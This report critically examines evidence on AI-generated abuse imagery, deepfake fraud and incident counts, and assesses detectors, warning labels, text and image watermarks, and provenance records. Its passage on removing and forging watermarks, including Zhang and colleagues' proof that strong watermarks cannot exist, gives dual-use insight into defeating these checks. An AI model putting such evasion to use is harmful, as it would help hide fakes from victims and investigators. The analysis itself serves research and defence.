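Most schools had not discussed the risk with pupils when Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Liu did their research. Pfefferkorn says in an interview with Stanford HAI (2025) that schools' responses to incidents often made matters worse for the victims.

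In the New Jersey case, the girls reportedly did not know who had made the images, whether copies still existed or whether the school district had punished anyone, according to *Combatting deepfakes* (2024). A pupil in that position may sit in class beside the person responsible without knowing it.

The Report's other evidence on schools is a 2025 paper by Wei and others, who interviewed 17 US educators. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a small study in which the educators expressed increasing concern. The paper's title, which begins "We're utterly ill-prepared to deal with something like this", quotes one of the educators. The interviews can show what teachers lack, such as a plan for responding to a fake, but they don't measure how often fakes appear.

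### Harm that does not depend on deception

Sexual images of children do harm even when everyone knows they are fake, so Bengio and colleagues conclude that detection alone cannot address every risk from synthetic content.

In the Almendralejo case, the pupils who made and shared the pictures knew that an app had produced them. The girls were harmed by how the pictures portrayed them to people they saw every day. They had never used the app, so safeguards that protect only an app's users could not have helped them. A UNICEF representative told Global Issues that any child whose picture or identity appears in such material is a direct victim. The IWF quotes Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, as saying that children who contact Childline about such images are often frightened and ashamed.

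The best figures on lasting harm come from survivors whose abuse was photographed. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% said they constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said they already had been. A child shown in a fake has reason to fear recognition too, since the face is real. But the survey predates image generators, and the survivors had also suffered physical abuse, so its percentages cannot be applied to victims of nudify apps.

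Some synthetic images are made from photographs of real abuse. The IWF describes a woman, now in her twenties, who was abused between the ages of three and eight. Pictures of that abuse still circulate, and offenders have used them to make new ones. Another survivor told the Guardian that AI had made her trauma feel ongoing more than a decade later, and that she feared altered pictures might make the abuse look harmless. IWF analysts can sometimes tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know that the scene never took place.

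AI-generated images also take up investigators' time, because police who find an unfamiliar image have to work out whether it shows a child who needs rescuing. They may spend days looking for a child who does not exist, or dismiss a real photograph as AI-generated and leave a child in danger. A reliable detector would help police more than it would help a school. But they would still have to investigate synthetic images, which may show a real child photographed by someone nearby.

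It is harder to argue that an image causes harm when it is entirely synthetic and resembles no real child. UNICEF argues that such material normalises the sexual exploitation of children and increases demand. Some people claim that it has no victim, or could give offenders a harmless substitute, but the IWF says there is no evidence that it reduces offending. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff also reject the view that it is harmless.

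Some evidence suggests, but does not prove, that viewing abuse material leads to further abuse. In a 2021 survey of 5,171 people by Protect Children, a Finnish organisation, 44% said that viewing such material had made them think about seeking contact with children, and 37% said they had sought it. The survey covered abuse material in general and relied on anonymous users' accounts of their own behaviour. People already inclined to approach children may also be more likely to view this material, so the survey cannot show how much of the behaviour was caused by viewing it. AI-generated images harm the children whose faces or past abuse appear in them, whether or not viewing leads to further abuse.

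## Is the harm growing, or only the reporting of it?

Both the harm and the reporting of it have probably grown, but the available counts cannot show by how much. The International AI Safety Report 2026 illustrates the rise with a chart of news events about AI-generated content, which have increased sharply since 2021. That count goes up when criminals use AI more often, but also when journalists write about it more or when the people keeping the count change their method.

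### How the OECD's monitor works

The chart shows how many events with the label "content generation" appeared each month in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software builds the monitor entirely from news stories, as the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains. A service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into one event. The monitor takes the events that concern AI, about 1,000 a day, and language models from OpenAI do most of the remaining work:

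1. A small model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. In an incident, an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. In a hazard, it plausibly could.
2. The models classify each article in the same way. If most of an event's articles disagree with its label, the label changes.
3. Another model reads three articles from leading outlets and writes a title, a summary and further labels, such as the type of harm.
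4. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a long trial or scandal may raise the count more than once.

The OECD has used this method since November 2024. It previously used older machine-learning techniques and is now relabelling the earlier entries. Until it finishes, a chart that runs from before 2024 to the present combines two counting methods.

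### What the label covers

The label "content generation" describes what the AI system did, not the harm that followed. Six entries from 26 and 27 November 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* carry this label. Only one clearly belongs with the crimes in section 2.1.1. In that case, police charged a former deputy mayor in Australia over AI-generated child abuse material. Two concern election deepfakes in Brazil and Spain, and two concern AI videos from Iranian and Russian state media. The sixth is an Estonian government warning about data security in AI tools such as DeepSeek.

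The entries also differ in size, but each adds one to the total. The Brazilian entry covers more than 2,500 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated political content, while the Australian entry covers a single suspect.

Some entries don't describe a particular event. OECD's *AI-Driven Scams Surge with Deepfakes and Realistic Impersonations in 2026* records a general warning from experts, which the monitor classed as an incident. OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) records an article about how fast deepfakes are multiplying. Journalists who report that deepfakes are increasing can therefore raise the count that others cite as evidence of the increase.

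### The counts for 2026

The monitor recorded about 50 AI content events a month in early 2020, over 200 in early 2024 and nearly 500 in January 2026. These figures come from Zero Hedge's *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket*, which republishes a chart by the data company Statista, based on OECD data.

The January figure of nearly 500 content events is hard to reconcile with the OECD's description of its own monitor, which gives two averages for incidents and hazards of every kind, about 10 a day in one place and about 30 in another. Those are roughly 300 and 900 a month, so the January figure fits only the higher average unless the month was exceptional. It may have been, because the scandal over Grok's sexualised images ran through most of January.

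By late November 2026, the monitor held about 19,438 incidents and hazards of all types. The OECD notes on the same page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using a share allows for the growth in AI coverage, but the share would also fall if news outlets published many more stories about AI companies' stock prices, even if the number of victims were rising.

*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media and child safety, and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. Some themes gain share, some come and go, and others decline. The paper presents these as patterns in media coverage, which describes the data more accurately than "incidents" does.

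### The AI Incident Database

Anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors combine reports about the same event into one numbered incident. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that recorded incidents grew by 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Reports of malicious use, particularly scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022. Researchers produced the eightfold figure by using a language model to sort the incidents by type, a method they have not yet fully validated.

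Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The editors' own searches also affect the count. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 109 incidents added between February and April 2026, of which 22 were scams with synthetic media and 11 involved sexual images or sexualised harassment. Atherton had been searching news sources in the Balkans and southeastern Europe for cases the database had missed. At least nine of the 22 scams date from 2023 to 2025, including a 2023 fake video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić, so a chart of incidents by the date they were added would overstate how many scams happened in spring 2026.

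Grouping can also hide a lot of harm. The AI Incident Database counts "Quantum AI", an investment fraud that began around 2020 and has operated in many countries, as one incident.

Both collections show cases rising, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because both depend on what journalists choose to cover. Their totals also differ widely. The AI Incident Database added 109 incidents of every kind in three months, while the OECD's monitor recorded nearly 500 content events in one month.

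### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 frauds with AI-generated content in the first year. In half of them, the victim realises that AI was involved, a fifth of those victims tell someone, and a fifth of the cases they disclose reach the news. The monitor would record 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 20 cases.

| | Actual frauds | Victim notices AI | Victim tells someone | Case reaches the news | Other entries | Monitor's count |
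|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 20 |
| Second year: more press interest, broader definition | 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10 | 40 |
| Second year: more fraud, better fakes | 2,000 | 25% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 20 |

In one version of the second year, the number of frauds stays the same, but the count doubles because newspapers cover more of them and the monitor starts to include ten general warnings. In the other version, fraud doubles, but the count stays the same because the fakes are so much better that only a quarter of victims notice them.

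### Why cases stay hidden

Under-reporting does not distort a trend if the share of cases reported stays constant. If one case in 50 always reached the news, the growth rate would be right even though the total would be far too low. But several causes of under-reporting change over time, and not all in the same direction.

Bengio and colleagues point out that shame and fear keep both people and institutions silent. A company may not want customers to know that it paid an impostor, and Arup took three months to confirm publicly that it was the victim of the Hong Kong video call scam. Someone who complains about a fake nude image may have to show it to strangers. Publicity can make victims more willing to come forward, which would raise the number of reports even if the number of crimes stayed the same.

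Better technology, by contrast, makes harm less likely to be reported, because victims can't report what they don't notice, and more fluent messages and more convincing fakes are harder to spot.

Victims who do come forward may have nowhere to record AI's part in the harm. British bank statistics, for instance, have no category for it. Booth notes that the EU's AI Act and a California law require AI developers to report only the most serious incidents to the authorities. An ordinary romance scam probably wouldn't qualify, and its victim usually doesn't know which developer's model the scammer used. Even in the AI Incident Database, the developer is unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023. Atherton says that stories about scams on Facebook or Instagram name Meta, but not the tool that made the fake.

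Bengio and colleagues call for several ways to report or detect incidents. The OECD is developing a form for open submissions and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These would bring in cases that newspapers miss, but they would also make the count jump again for reasons unrelated to the amount of harm.

### Use, damage and the difference AI makes

"Is AI crime growing?" combines three questions:

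- How often do criminals use AI-generated content?
- How much damage do those crimes do?
- How much of that damage would have happened without AI?

Criminals can use more AI without doing more harm. If a gang replaces its translators with ChatGPT, it goes from using AI for none of its messages to using it for all of them, yet its victims may lose the same amount as before. With nudify apps, by contrast, AI probably accounts for most of the harm, since few schoolchildren could have made a convincing fake nude by hand.

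In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, AI-written phishing emails did only as well as those written by human experts, so replacing an expert with AI would do no extra harm by itself. The harm would grow if criminals used the savings to send far more personalised emails, or if people who could never have written such emails themselves began using AI to write them.

News counts mainly indicate how often criminals use AI, and the FBI's $893 million is an estimate of losses in complaints that mention AI. Neither figure shows how much criminals would have taken without AI. Bengio and colleagues warn of a related problem in their section on cyberattacks, where a rise in recorded attacks may be due to AI or to better detection.

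### A graded judgement about phishing

A table in the same section contains the Report's most explicit assessment of AI's contribution. For each type of threat, it gives the trend between 2024 and 2025, the evidence that attackers use AI, and a verdict on AI's part in the trend. The strongest verdict is for phishing and deepfakes, where AI is "very likely" to have contributed. For the theft of data and login details, AI's contribution "appears to be limited" and is probably secondary to other factors.

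Grading the verdicts is more useful than calling an attack "AI-enabled", because it distinguishes strong cases from weak ones. But the grade reflects only how confident the writers are that AI contributed. Even if AI very likely contributed to an increase, it could be responsible for only a small fraction of it.

Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for their conclusion about phishing and deepfakes: AI can do the work, and several sources report that multiple groups of attackers use it in real operations. Both would also be true if AI had merely replaced human writers. They are therefore good evidence that attackers use AI, but weaker evidence that AI caused the rise.

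The trend is also a poor match for the row. The only number given is a 32% rise in "identity-based attacks" in the first half of 2025. These attacks try to get into accounts with someone else's login details, and many involve no deceptive message, voice or picture. The table also links the rise to AI more firmly than the number's source does, which says only that the escalation "may reflect" attackers' growing use of AI.

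Much of this evidence appears to come from companies. Four of the five quotations in the row carry an asterisk that the Report also attaches to publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Reports from technology and security companies are valuable because these companies see attacks that no university could observe. But they mainly see their own customers and users, and those that sell protection benefit when a threat looks large.

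### What the UN panel says

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) also reports that child sexual abuse material made with AI and "deepfake-enabled sexual violence" now circulate more often online, and that they disproportionately harm women and children.

The figures the panel cites do not show the growth it describes. It says the number of children targeted is "increasing alarmingly", but UNICEF's estimate comes from a single survey, which cannot show an increase. The panel also describes AI-generated material of this kind as increasing exponentially, but the IWF's total of such files rose by only 14% in 2025. That description is closer to the truth for videos alone.

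The United Nations panel also says that about 99% of deepfake videos target girls and women. Deeptrace's 2019 findings make that figure plausible for pornographic deepfakes, but it is much less plausible for all deepfake videos, which now include many political fakes and celebrity investment scams.

Fraud receives less attention. The executive summary by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists it among the malicious uses that advanced AI may make possible for novices in the future, although fraudsters have been using AI for years. The panel will publish its next annual report in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

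### Measurements that would settle more

A victim survey that asked a new sample the same questions every year would avoid most of the problems with news counts. It should cover only the past 12 months, since the share of people who have ever been targets can keep rising even when the yearly number of victims is steady. UNICEF's survey covered that period, unlike the 2023 ten-country survey of sexual deepfakes, and later rounds could produce a trend if the questions stay the same.

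Such surveys have to be large because the experience is rare. If the share of victims in a country rose by half, from 2.2% to 3.3%, researchers would have only an even chance of detecting the change with 1,600 people in each round, about the number per country in the 2023 survey.

Police and banks could also record on their forms whether a case involved AI. The FBI has begun to do so, and its 2026 figures will allow a first comparison between years if it keeps the same definition. But the number of complaints that mention AI may rise just because more people have heard of voice cloning. NCMEC's experience with Amazon shows the danger of using a single tick box for everything related to AI. A better form would distinguish a victim's suspicion that AI was used from an investigator's finding, and both from cases in which a fake AI product was only the bait.

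Audits could correct for AI use that victims fail to notice. Investigators would draw a random sample of closed fraud cases, examine the messages, recordings and seized computers, and judge whether the criminals had used AI. A sample of 400 cases would estimate the share involving AI to within about five percentage points. None of the loss figures from the FBI, the FTC or UK Finance is based on such an audit. An audit would still miss some cases, because most phone calls leave no recording and a translated message may show no trace of the software.

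Booth reports that Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is working with the AI Incident Database on a framework for interpreting noisy data from news reports, using methods borrowed from disease surveillance.

The hardest thing to measure is how much harm would have occurred without AI, and sudden changes in access offer one of the few chances to measure it. X limited Grok's image feature to paying users on 9 January 2026. A count of sexualised images before and after that date would have shown how many depended on free and easy access, though it would have missed images that users went on to make with other tools. The CCDH's count ended on 8 January, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

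## How well do detectors, labels and watermarks work?

Detectors often fail on fakes unlike those in their training data. Watermarks are much more dependable, but only on content from developers who use them. There is little evidence that general warnings help people spot deepfakes, and such warnings can make people doubt genuine videos. The Report says detectors do about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes. This figure applies to free research software, which did roughly as well as guessing on those deepfakes. The best commercial detectors still got 11% to 22% of items wrong.

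### How a detector learns and how researchers score it

Developers train a detector's neural network on a large collection of correctly labelled real and fake items. The network gives every item a score, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until fakes tend to score higher than real items. Developers don't specify which features the network should use, so it may learn traces that generators leave in the fine texture of a picture, or an incidental feature of the collection, such as a file format that only the fakes share. A detector that relies on such an incidental feature does very well on test items from the same collection but badly on items from other sources.

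A detector gives each item a score, and its user chooses a threshold above which items are treated as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real items. Researchers therefore often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

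### Tests on deepfakes from 2024

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on material people had come across online. It came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service for journalists and later the general public, and from posts on X that other users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites in 52 languages.

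The researchers compared how three free detectors for each medium performed on older academic datasets and on the new collection. They then retrained the free detectors on 60% of the new material and tested them on the other 40%. They also tested 22 commercial detectors from seven companies.

| Medium | Average AUC of free detectors, older datasets | Average AUC of free detectors, 2024 deepfakes | Fall | Best accuracy after retraining | Best commercial accuracy |
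|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 41% | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 48% | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 45% | 69% | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues give the fall for video as 50%, but the results they list for the three video detectors show a fall of 41%. The higher figure may come from an earlier version of their analysis. Their figures for audio and images match the table.

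"About 50% worse" understates how badly the detectors did. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector that starts near 1 and loses half its AUC can no longer tell real items from fakes. Bengio and colleagues also leave out the retrained and commercial detectors, which did much better. The retrained free detectors came close to the commercial ones for video and audio, and Chandra and colleagues suspect that the companies' main advantage is a better choice of training examples.

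The audio results probably overstate the accuracy of the commercial detectors, because these detectors were also used to label some of the recordings. When the analysts who labelled the collection could find no reliable source for a recording, they marked it as fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts are at least 90% accurate, more than any detector they tested. They inferred this from a second check of a tenth of the material, in which the head of the labelling team disagreed with the other labellers less than 10% of the time. That agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because the labellers and their head could have made the same mistakes. The analysts could also search for the original recording and read fact-checkers' reports, whereas the detectors had only the file.

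People often submitted items because they could not judge them, which made the test harder than everyday use. But the researchers excluded items that their own analysts could not label, which made it easier.

Even after retraining, the audio detectors were about 7% less accurate on languages other than English and 18% less accurate on recordings with background music. The video detectors made more errors on scenes in which only some faces were fake, and the image detectors made more errors on pictures with text over them.

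### Image detectors in 2026

Newer detectors depend on their training examples in much the same way. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) compared five detectors on academic image sets. One, LaRE², was right 99.6% of the time on a set like its training material and 62.4% of the time on another. Two others, including DIRE, scored above 99% on both sets, but near-perfect scores have been misleading for a related detector before. DistilDIRE, a smaller version of DIRE, was one of the free detectors in the 2024 test, where its AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.52.

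Training examples also affect how often a detector wrongly flags genuine photographs. In *SSAFE* (2026), researchers trained the same kind of detector on four collections of pictures, then tested each version on recent photographs and on pictures from 28 recent generators. One version caught every picture from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 but flagged 70% of the real photographs. The version trained on the researchers' own collection caught 94% of the GPT-Image-1 pictures and flagged fewer than 2% of the real ones. That collection was the smallest of the four, with 10,000 pictures, so careful selection can matter more than quantity. However, the researchers also assembled the test, and an outside test might be less favourable.

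A detector can still work better on some fakes than on others even if its developers keep adding new ones to its training data. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a test of a regularly updated detector on nearly 52,000 images, half of them real and half made by 21 modern generators. The results were "sharply bimodal", meaning they fell into two distinct groups depending on the generator, so an average over all 21 hides the generators on which the detector does badly.

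Distortion makes detection even harder. *REALIS* (2026) compared results on clean and distorted images. The average score fell from 0.87 to 0.65 for detectors retrained on the paper's dataset, from 0.72 to 0.54 for detectors used as supplied, and from 0.73 to 0.59 for general-purpose AI models that can interpret images. Images also lose quality when people crop, compress and forward them, though not necessarily in the ways the paper tested.

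### Detectors for AI-written text

Text contains less information for a detector to use than a picture does, and a person and a model can easily write the same short sentence. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, cite research showing that several text detectors were biased against non-native English writers. They add that OpenAI was telling teachers at the time that such detectors did not work.

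More recent results are better. On full articles, some software did at least as well as the five experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study. Zhao and colleagues' simple statistical model could still tell most of GPT-5's answers from people's, though it might fail if GPT-5 adopted a careless persona.

### Why most flagged items can be real

When fakes are rare, most of the items that a detector flags are real. The same is true of the phone voices that people suspect are cloned. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 items are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real items. It flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real items, so only about 15% of the flagged items are fake. If half the items were fake, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

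A detector's flags are less reliable when fakes are rare. In the 2024 test, 99% of the images flagged by the best commercial image detector were fake, but so were nearly two-thirds of all the images in the test. Its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 1% of the real images. With the same error rates on a website where 1% of images were fake, only around four in ten of its flags would be correct, and it would miss 29% of the fakes.

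A detector is therefore more useful to a journalist who has reason to doubt a clip than to a platform that scans every upload. The platform could have its staff review the flagged items. If it deleted everything the detector in the first example flagged, it would remove five or six genuine items for every fake.

### A warning that a deepfake is present

The Report's figures for warning labels, 10.7% and 21.6%, come from an experiment that tested a general warning. Nobody in the experiment saw a label on the fake video, although the figures give the impression that most viewers took a labelled fake for real. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) is the journal version of the study that the Report cites.

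They recruited 1,093 people in the UK, who all watched a one-minute interview with the actor Tom Cruise and then five more clips. The researchers divided them into three groups:

- The first group saw five genuine clips, and 34.1% said they had noticed something out of the ordinary.
- The second group saw four of those clips and a high-quality deepfake of Cruise, and 32.9% noticed something out of the ordinary.
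- The third group saw the same clips as the second, after a warning that at least one was a deepfake. When asked which, 21.6% chose the deepfake and nothing else.

The 10.7% figure does not appear in the journal version. It is presumably the share of the second group who picked out the deepfake as odd. If so, part of the rise from 10.7% to 21.6% could be due to a change of question, because the researchers asked the second group about anything unusual and the third group about deepfakes.

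The 21.6% is also a strict measure, because Lewis and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all five clips. Someone who judged each clip correctly 74% of the time would get all five right in only about 22% of attempts (0.74⁵ = 0.22), if the judgements were independent. Some 45% of the warned group chose more than one clip, and they were counted as wrong even if they had chosen the deepfake. The share who recognised the deepfake could therefore be between 21.6% and about 67%, so the Report's comment that most people were "still failing to spot deepfakes" may be wrong even for this experiment.

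The 78.4% who answered incorrectly all mistook one or more genuine clips for deepfakes. The experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes the warning caused, because the researchers did not ask the unwarned groups which clips were deepfakes. The words "at least one" may also have encouraged people to choose several.

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) provides better evidence on this point. Lewis and colleagues quote its finding that a general warning about deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve the accompanying videos, whether fake or real.

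### Labels on a particular video

Labelling a specific video as fake means viewers don't have to spot it themselves. Josephs (2023), in *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence*, found that a text label helped people detect deepfakes. Exaggerating the fake's visible flaws convinced them more than the label did, perhaps because they could then see the evidence.

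Knowing that a video is fake may not cancel its effect. Clark and Lewandowsky found in three experiments with a total of 673 people that deepfakes still influenced viewers who had been explicitly warned (*The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*). A label on a defamatory video may therefore only partly protect its target.

The wording of a label also matters. "Made with AI" describes how a video was made, and it applies equally to a harmless cartoon and a fake confession. "This event did not happen" is more useful to viewers, but someone has to investigate the event before applying that label. A platform can automate "Made with AI" labels if it can recognise AI content, so any errors in its detectors or watermark checks will also appear in its labels. Viewers may take the absence of a label as a sign that a video is real.

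### How a watermark works in text

Detectors look for traces that a generator leaves by accident, whereas a watermark is a trace that the developer adds on purpose. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a method for text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and those with higher scores are more likely to come next. The watermark adjusts the scores:

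1. Software converts the previous token into a number, using a fixed rule.
2. The number determines a random-looking split of the vocabulary into a favoured set and the rest.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of each favoured token.
4. The model picks its next token as usual, and the steps repeat.

Readers don't notice the watermark, because there are usually several suitable words and the bonus only makes the favoured ones more likely to be chosen. Anyone who knows the rule can check a text later, without access to the model, by recreating the favoured set at each position and counting how many of the text's tokens belong to it.

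An ordinary text also contains favoured tokens by chance. If g of its T tokens are favoured, and chance alone would make a share p of them favoured, the test is

z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p))

The top line is the number of favoured tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom line is the typical size of random variation. With 200 tokens and p = 0.5, chance would produce about 100 favoured tokens, give or take 7. A text with 130 has z = (130 − 100) / √50 = 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, so a 200-token text needs at least 129 favoured tokens to pass. In theory, about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would pass.

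In a test on about 500 passages of 200 tokens from a watermarked model, the method detected the watermark in 98.4% of them. The passages contained 159.5 favoured tokens on average. Most of the misses were predictable passages, such as near copies of existing text. After "Barack", a model will almost always write "Obama" whether or not that token is favoured, so that choice doesn't help detect the watermark.

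Watermarks are also hard to detect in short messages. A text would need at least 16 tokens to reach z = 4 even if every token were favoured, and about 45 at the average rate of favoured tokens in the experiment. Many of the one-line messages in a romance scam would be too short to check individually, although a platform could check a whole conversation at once.

The theoretical rate of false alarms may be too low. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports this test's false alarms on 500 texts at three settings. The rates were 2.4%, 6.8% and 11.2%, each higher than the theoretical rate. The paper proposes a rival test, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge one possible cause of the difference. A text that repeats the same pair of words gets the same result each time, so a chance match can count many times. They suggest counting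 each pair only once.

### How a watermark works in images

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's watermarking system for images, which uses two neural networks. An encoder makes tiny changes to a finished picture, and a decoder learns to tell changed pictures from unchanged ones. During training, software crops, rotates, compresses or recolours the pictures before they reach the decoder, so the networks have to find a signal that survives such edits. A limit on visible differences stops the encoder from changing the picture too much.

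The encoder works on finished pictures, so Google can use it with any image generator. The encoder has marked more than ten billion images and video frames. When the paper appeared, only selected testers could use the service that checks for the mark.

Gowal and colleagues tested a version of Google's watermark that the company offers to partner companies, using 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday edit. They set the decoder to wrongly report a watermark in 0.1% of unmarked pictures. At that setting, the decoder found the watermark in 99.98% of marked pictures after edits of random strength, and in 99.72% after the strongest edits. The best of the seven competing methods found 90.6% and 83.4% in the same two tests. People who looked for flaws in marked and unmarked pictures noticed fewer extra flaws with Google's method than with any competitor.

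The low rate of false alarms matters as much as the high rate of detection. If 1% of 10,000 pictures carried the watermark, the decoder would find nearly all 100 and wrongly flag about 10 others. About 91% of its flags would be correct, compared with 15% for the detector in the earlier example.

A watermark can also carry a message, such as a code for the model or company that made the picture. This version holds 136 bits (ones and zeros), and the decoder read 99.59% of them correctly after the pictures were edited. That averages about one wrong bit in every two pictures, so a developer who wants to trace a picture to a particular customer needs some redundancy in the code.

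The company tested its own product, and the tests covered everyday edits, not deliberate attacks. They also did not cover pictures that never had a watermark. If offenders' tools watermark 40% of their fakes, even a perfect decoder will find only that 40%. A negative result does not show that a picture is real, because a fake may have no watermark or one that the decoder does not recognise.

### Removal, forgery and an impossibility proof

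People can remove a watermark to hide a fake's origin. They can also forge one to make a genuine photograph look synthetic, which would help someone trying to discredit real evidence. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. Google can limit access to its encoder and decoder, but a developer that publishes its own gives attackers much more to study.

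Zhang and colleagues proved that no watermark can be "strong" under certain conditions. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without seriously reducing the quality of the content. Their proof rests on two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether an altered version is still as good a response to the original request.
- The attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality, and enough of these changes can lead to a wide range of other good responses.

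If both assumptions hold, the attacker can eventually produce an unwatermarked version of equal quality, even without knowing the watermark's secret rule. Zhang and colleagues also removed watermarks in practice from the output of several text and image systems, with little loss of quality. They expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI models improve.

The result guarantees the attacker an equally good output, but that output may differ from the original. This may not matter to a student who would accept a different essay on the same topic. But a blackmailer needs a picture that still resembles the victim, so the first assumption would have to cover likeness as well as general quality.

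Despite the proof, Zhang and colleagues consider "weak" watermarks, which survive only a specified set of changes, useful for tracing exact copies and for making misuse more expensive or inconvenient. Many people who share synthetic pictures have no reason to remove a watermark, or do not know it is there.

### Signed records of origin

Provenance metadata is stored with the file rather than inside the picture. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or image generator that follows the standard writes a record of how it made the file, adds a digital fingerprint of the contents and signs both with a secret key. Software then uses a matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the contents have changed since. An editing program can add its own signed entry, so the record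 shows each step.

A valid signature is strong evidence that a file came from a particular device or program. It does not prove that the scene was real, since a photographer can stage a picture or someone can give it a false caption.

The record's main weakness is that it is easy to lose. Gowal and colleagues note that software often strips metadata by accident and that anyone can remove it deliberately. The standard is therefore most useful when cameras, editing programs, messaging apps and social networks all support it. That requires many companies to spend money on a system that brings them little benefit until the others join. Older cameras don't create the record and existing photographs lack it, so for years to come a missing record will be poor evidence that a picture is fake.

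A detailed record of where a photo or video came from also reduces privacy. The time, place and device may help a court, but could endanger someone who secretly films a crime or a violent partner. People in that position need to be able to leave out identifying details without making the whole file look suspicious.

### Logs of what models produce

Comparing suspect content with a log of a model's outputs does not require altering the content or relying on watermarks or metadata, which can be damaged or lost.

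Gowal and colleagues explored storing fingerprints of images instead of the images themselves. These fingerprints still match after small edits, as do the hashes used to find altered copies of known abuse images.

False matches become more common as the log grows. If an unrelated picture has a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching any given entry, about 1% of unrelated pictures would match something in a log of ten billion entries. Storage also costs money, and Gowal and colleagues expect developers to keep fingerprints only for a limited time. A fake that resurfaces years later might no longer be in the log.

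The risk to users' privacy is greatest for text, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. A log that links each output to an account could help police find someone who made a fake nude, but it would also be valuable to hackers and intrusive governments. Logging complete images would add another risk, because the developer would be storing any abusive pictures its safeguards failed to block. Logging fingerprints of the images instead reduces that risk, but the log would still link each output to an account.

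### Whether several layers do better than one

Bengio and colleagues write that "new research shows" that combining methods can make up for the weaknesses of each. This is plausible, but the research they cite, by Gowal and colleagues, does not demonstrate it. Gowal and colleagues give good reasons for combining methods but report experiments on the watermark alone. They do not measure how many more fakes people would recognise with metadata, fingerprints and a watermark together.

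The benefit also depends on how someone combines the results. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of fakes and flag 5% of real items, their errors are unrelated, and 100 of 10,000 items are fake.

| Rule for flagging an item | Fakes caught | Real items flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector flags it | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Either detector flags it | 99 | 965 | 9% |
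| Both detectors flag it | 81 | 25 | 77% |

Flagging an item when either of two detectors does catches more fakes than using one detector alone, but it also wrongly flags almost twice as many genuine items. This might suit a hotline whose staff check every flagged item. Requiring both detectors to agree wrongly flags far fewer genuine items but misses more fakes, which might suit a platform that deletes flagged items automatically.

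In practice, two detectors' errors are usually related. Detectors with similar training data are likely to struggle with the same new generator, and the distortions in *REALIS* lowered scores for all three types of detector. Layers of protection help more when they fail for different reasons. For example, a watermark may survive after a social network strips the metadata. Gowal and colleagues suggest that a developer could guard against forged watermarks by also requiring a suspect picture to match a stored fingerprint.

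Using several methods together also helps to show that something is real. A news agency could publish a photograph with a signed record from the camera, which would be much stronger evidence than a detector finding nothing wrong.

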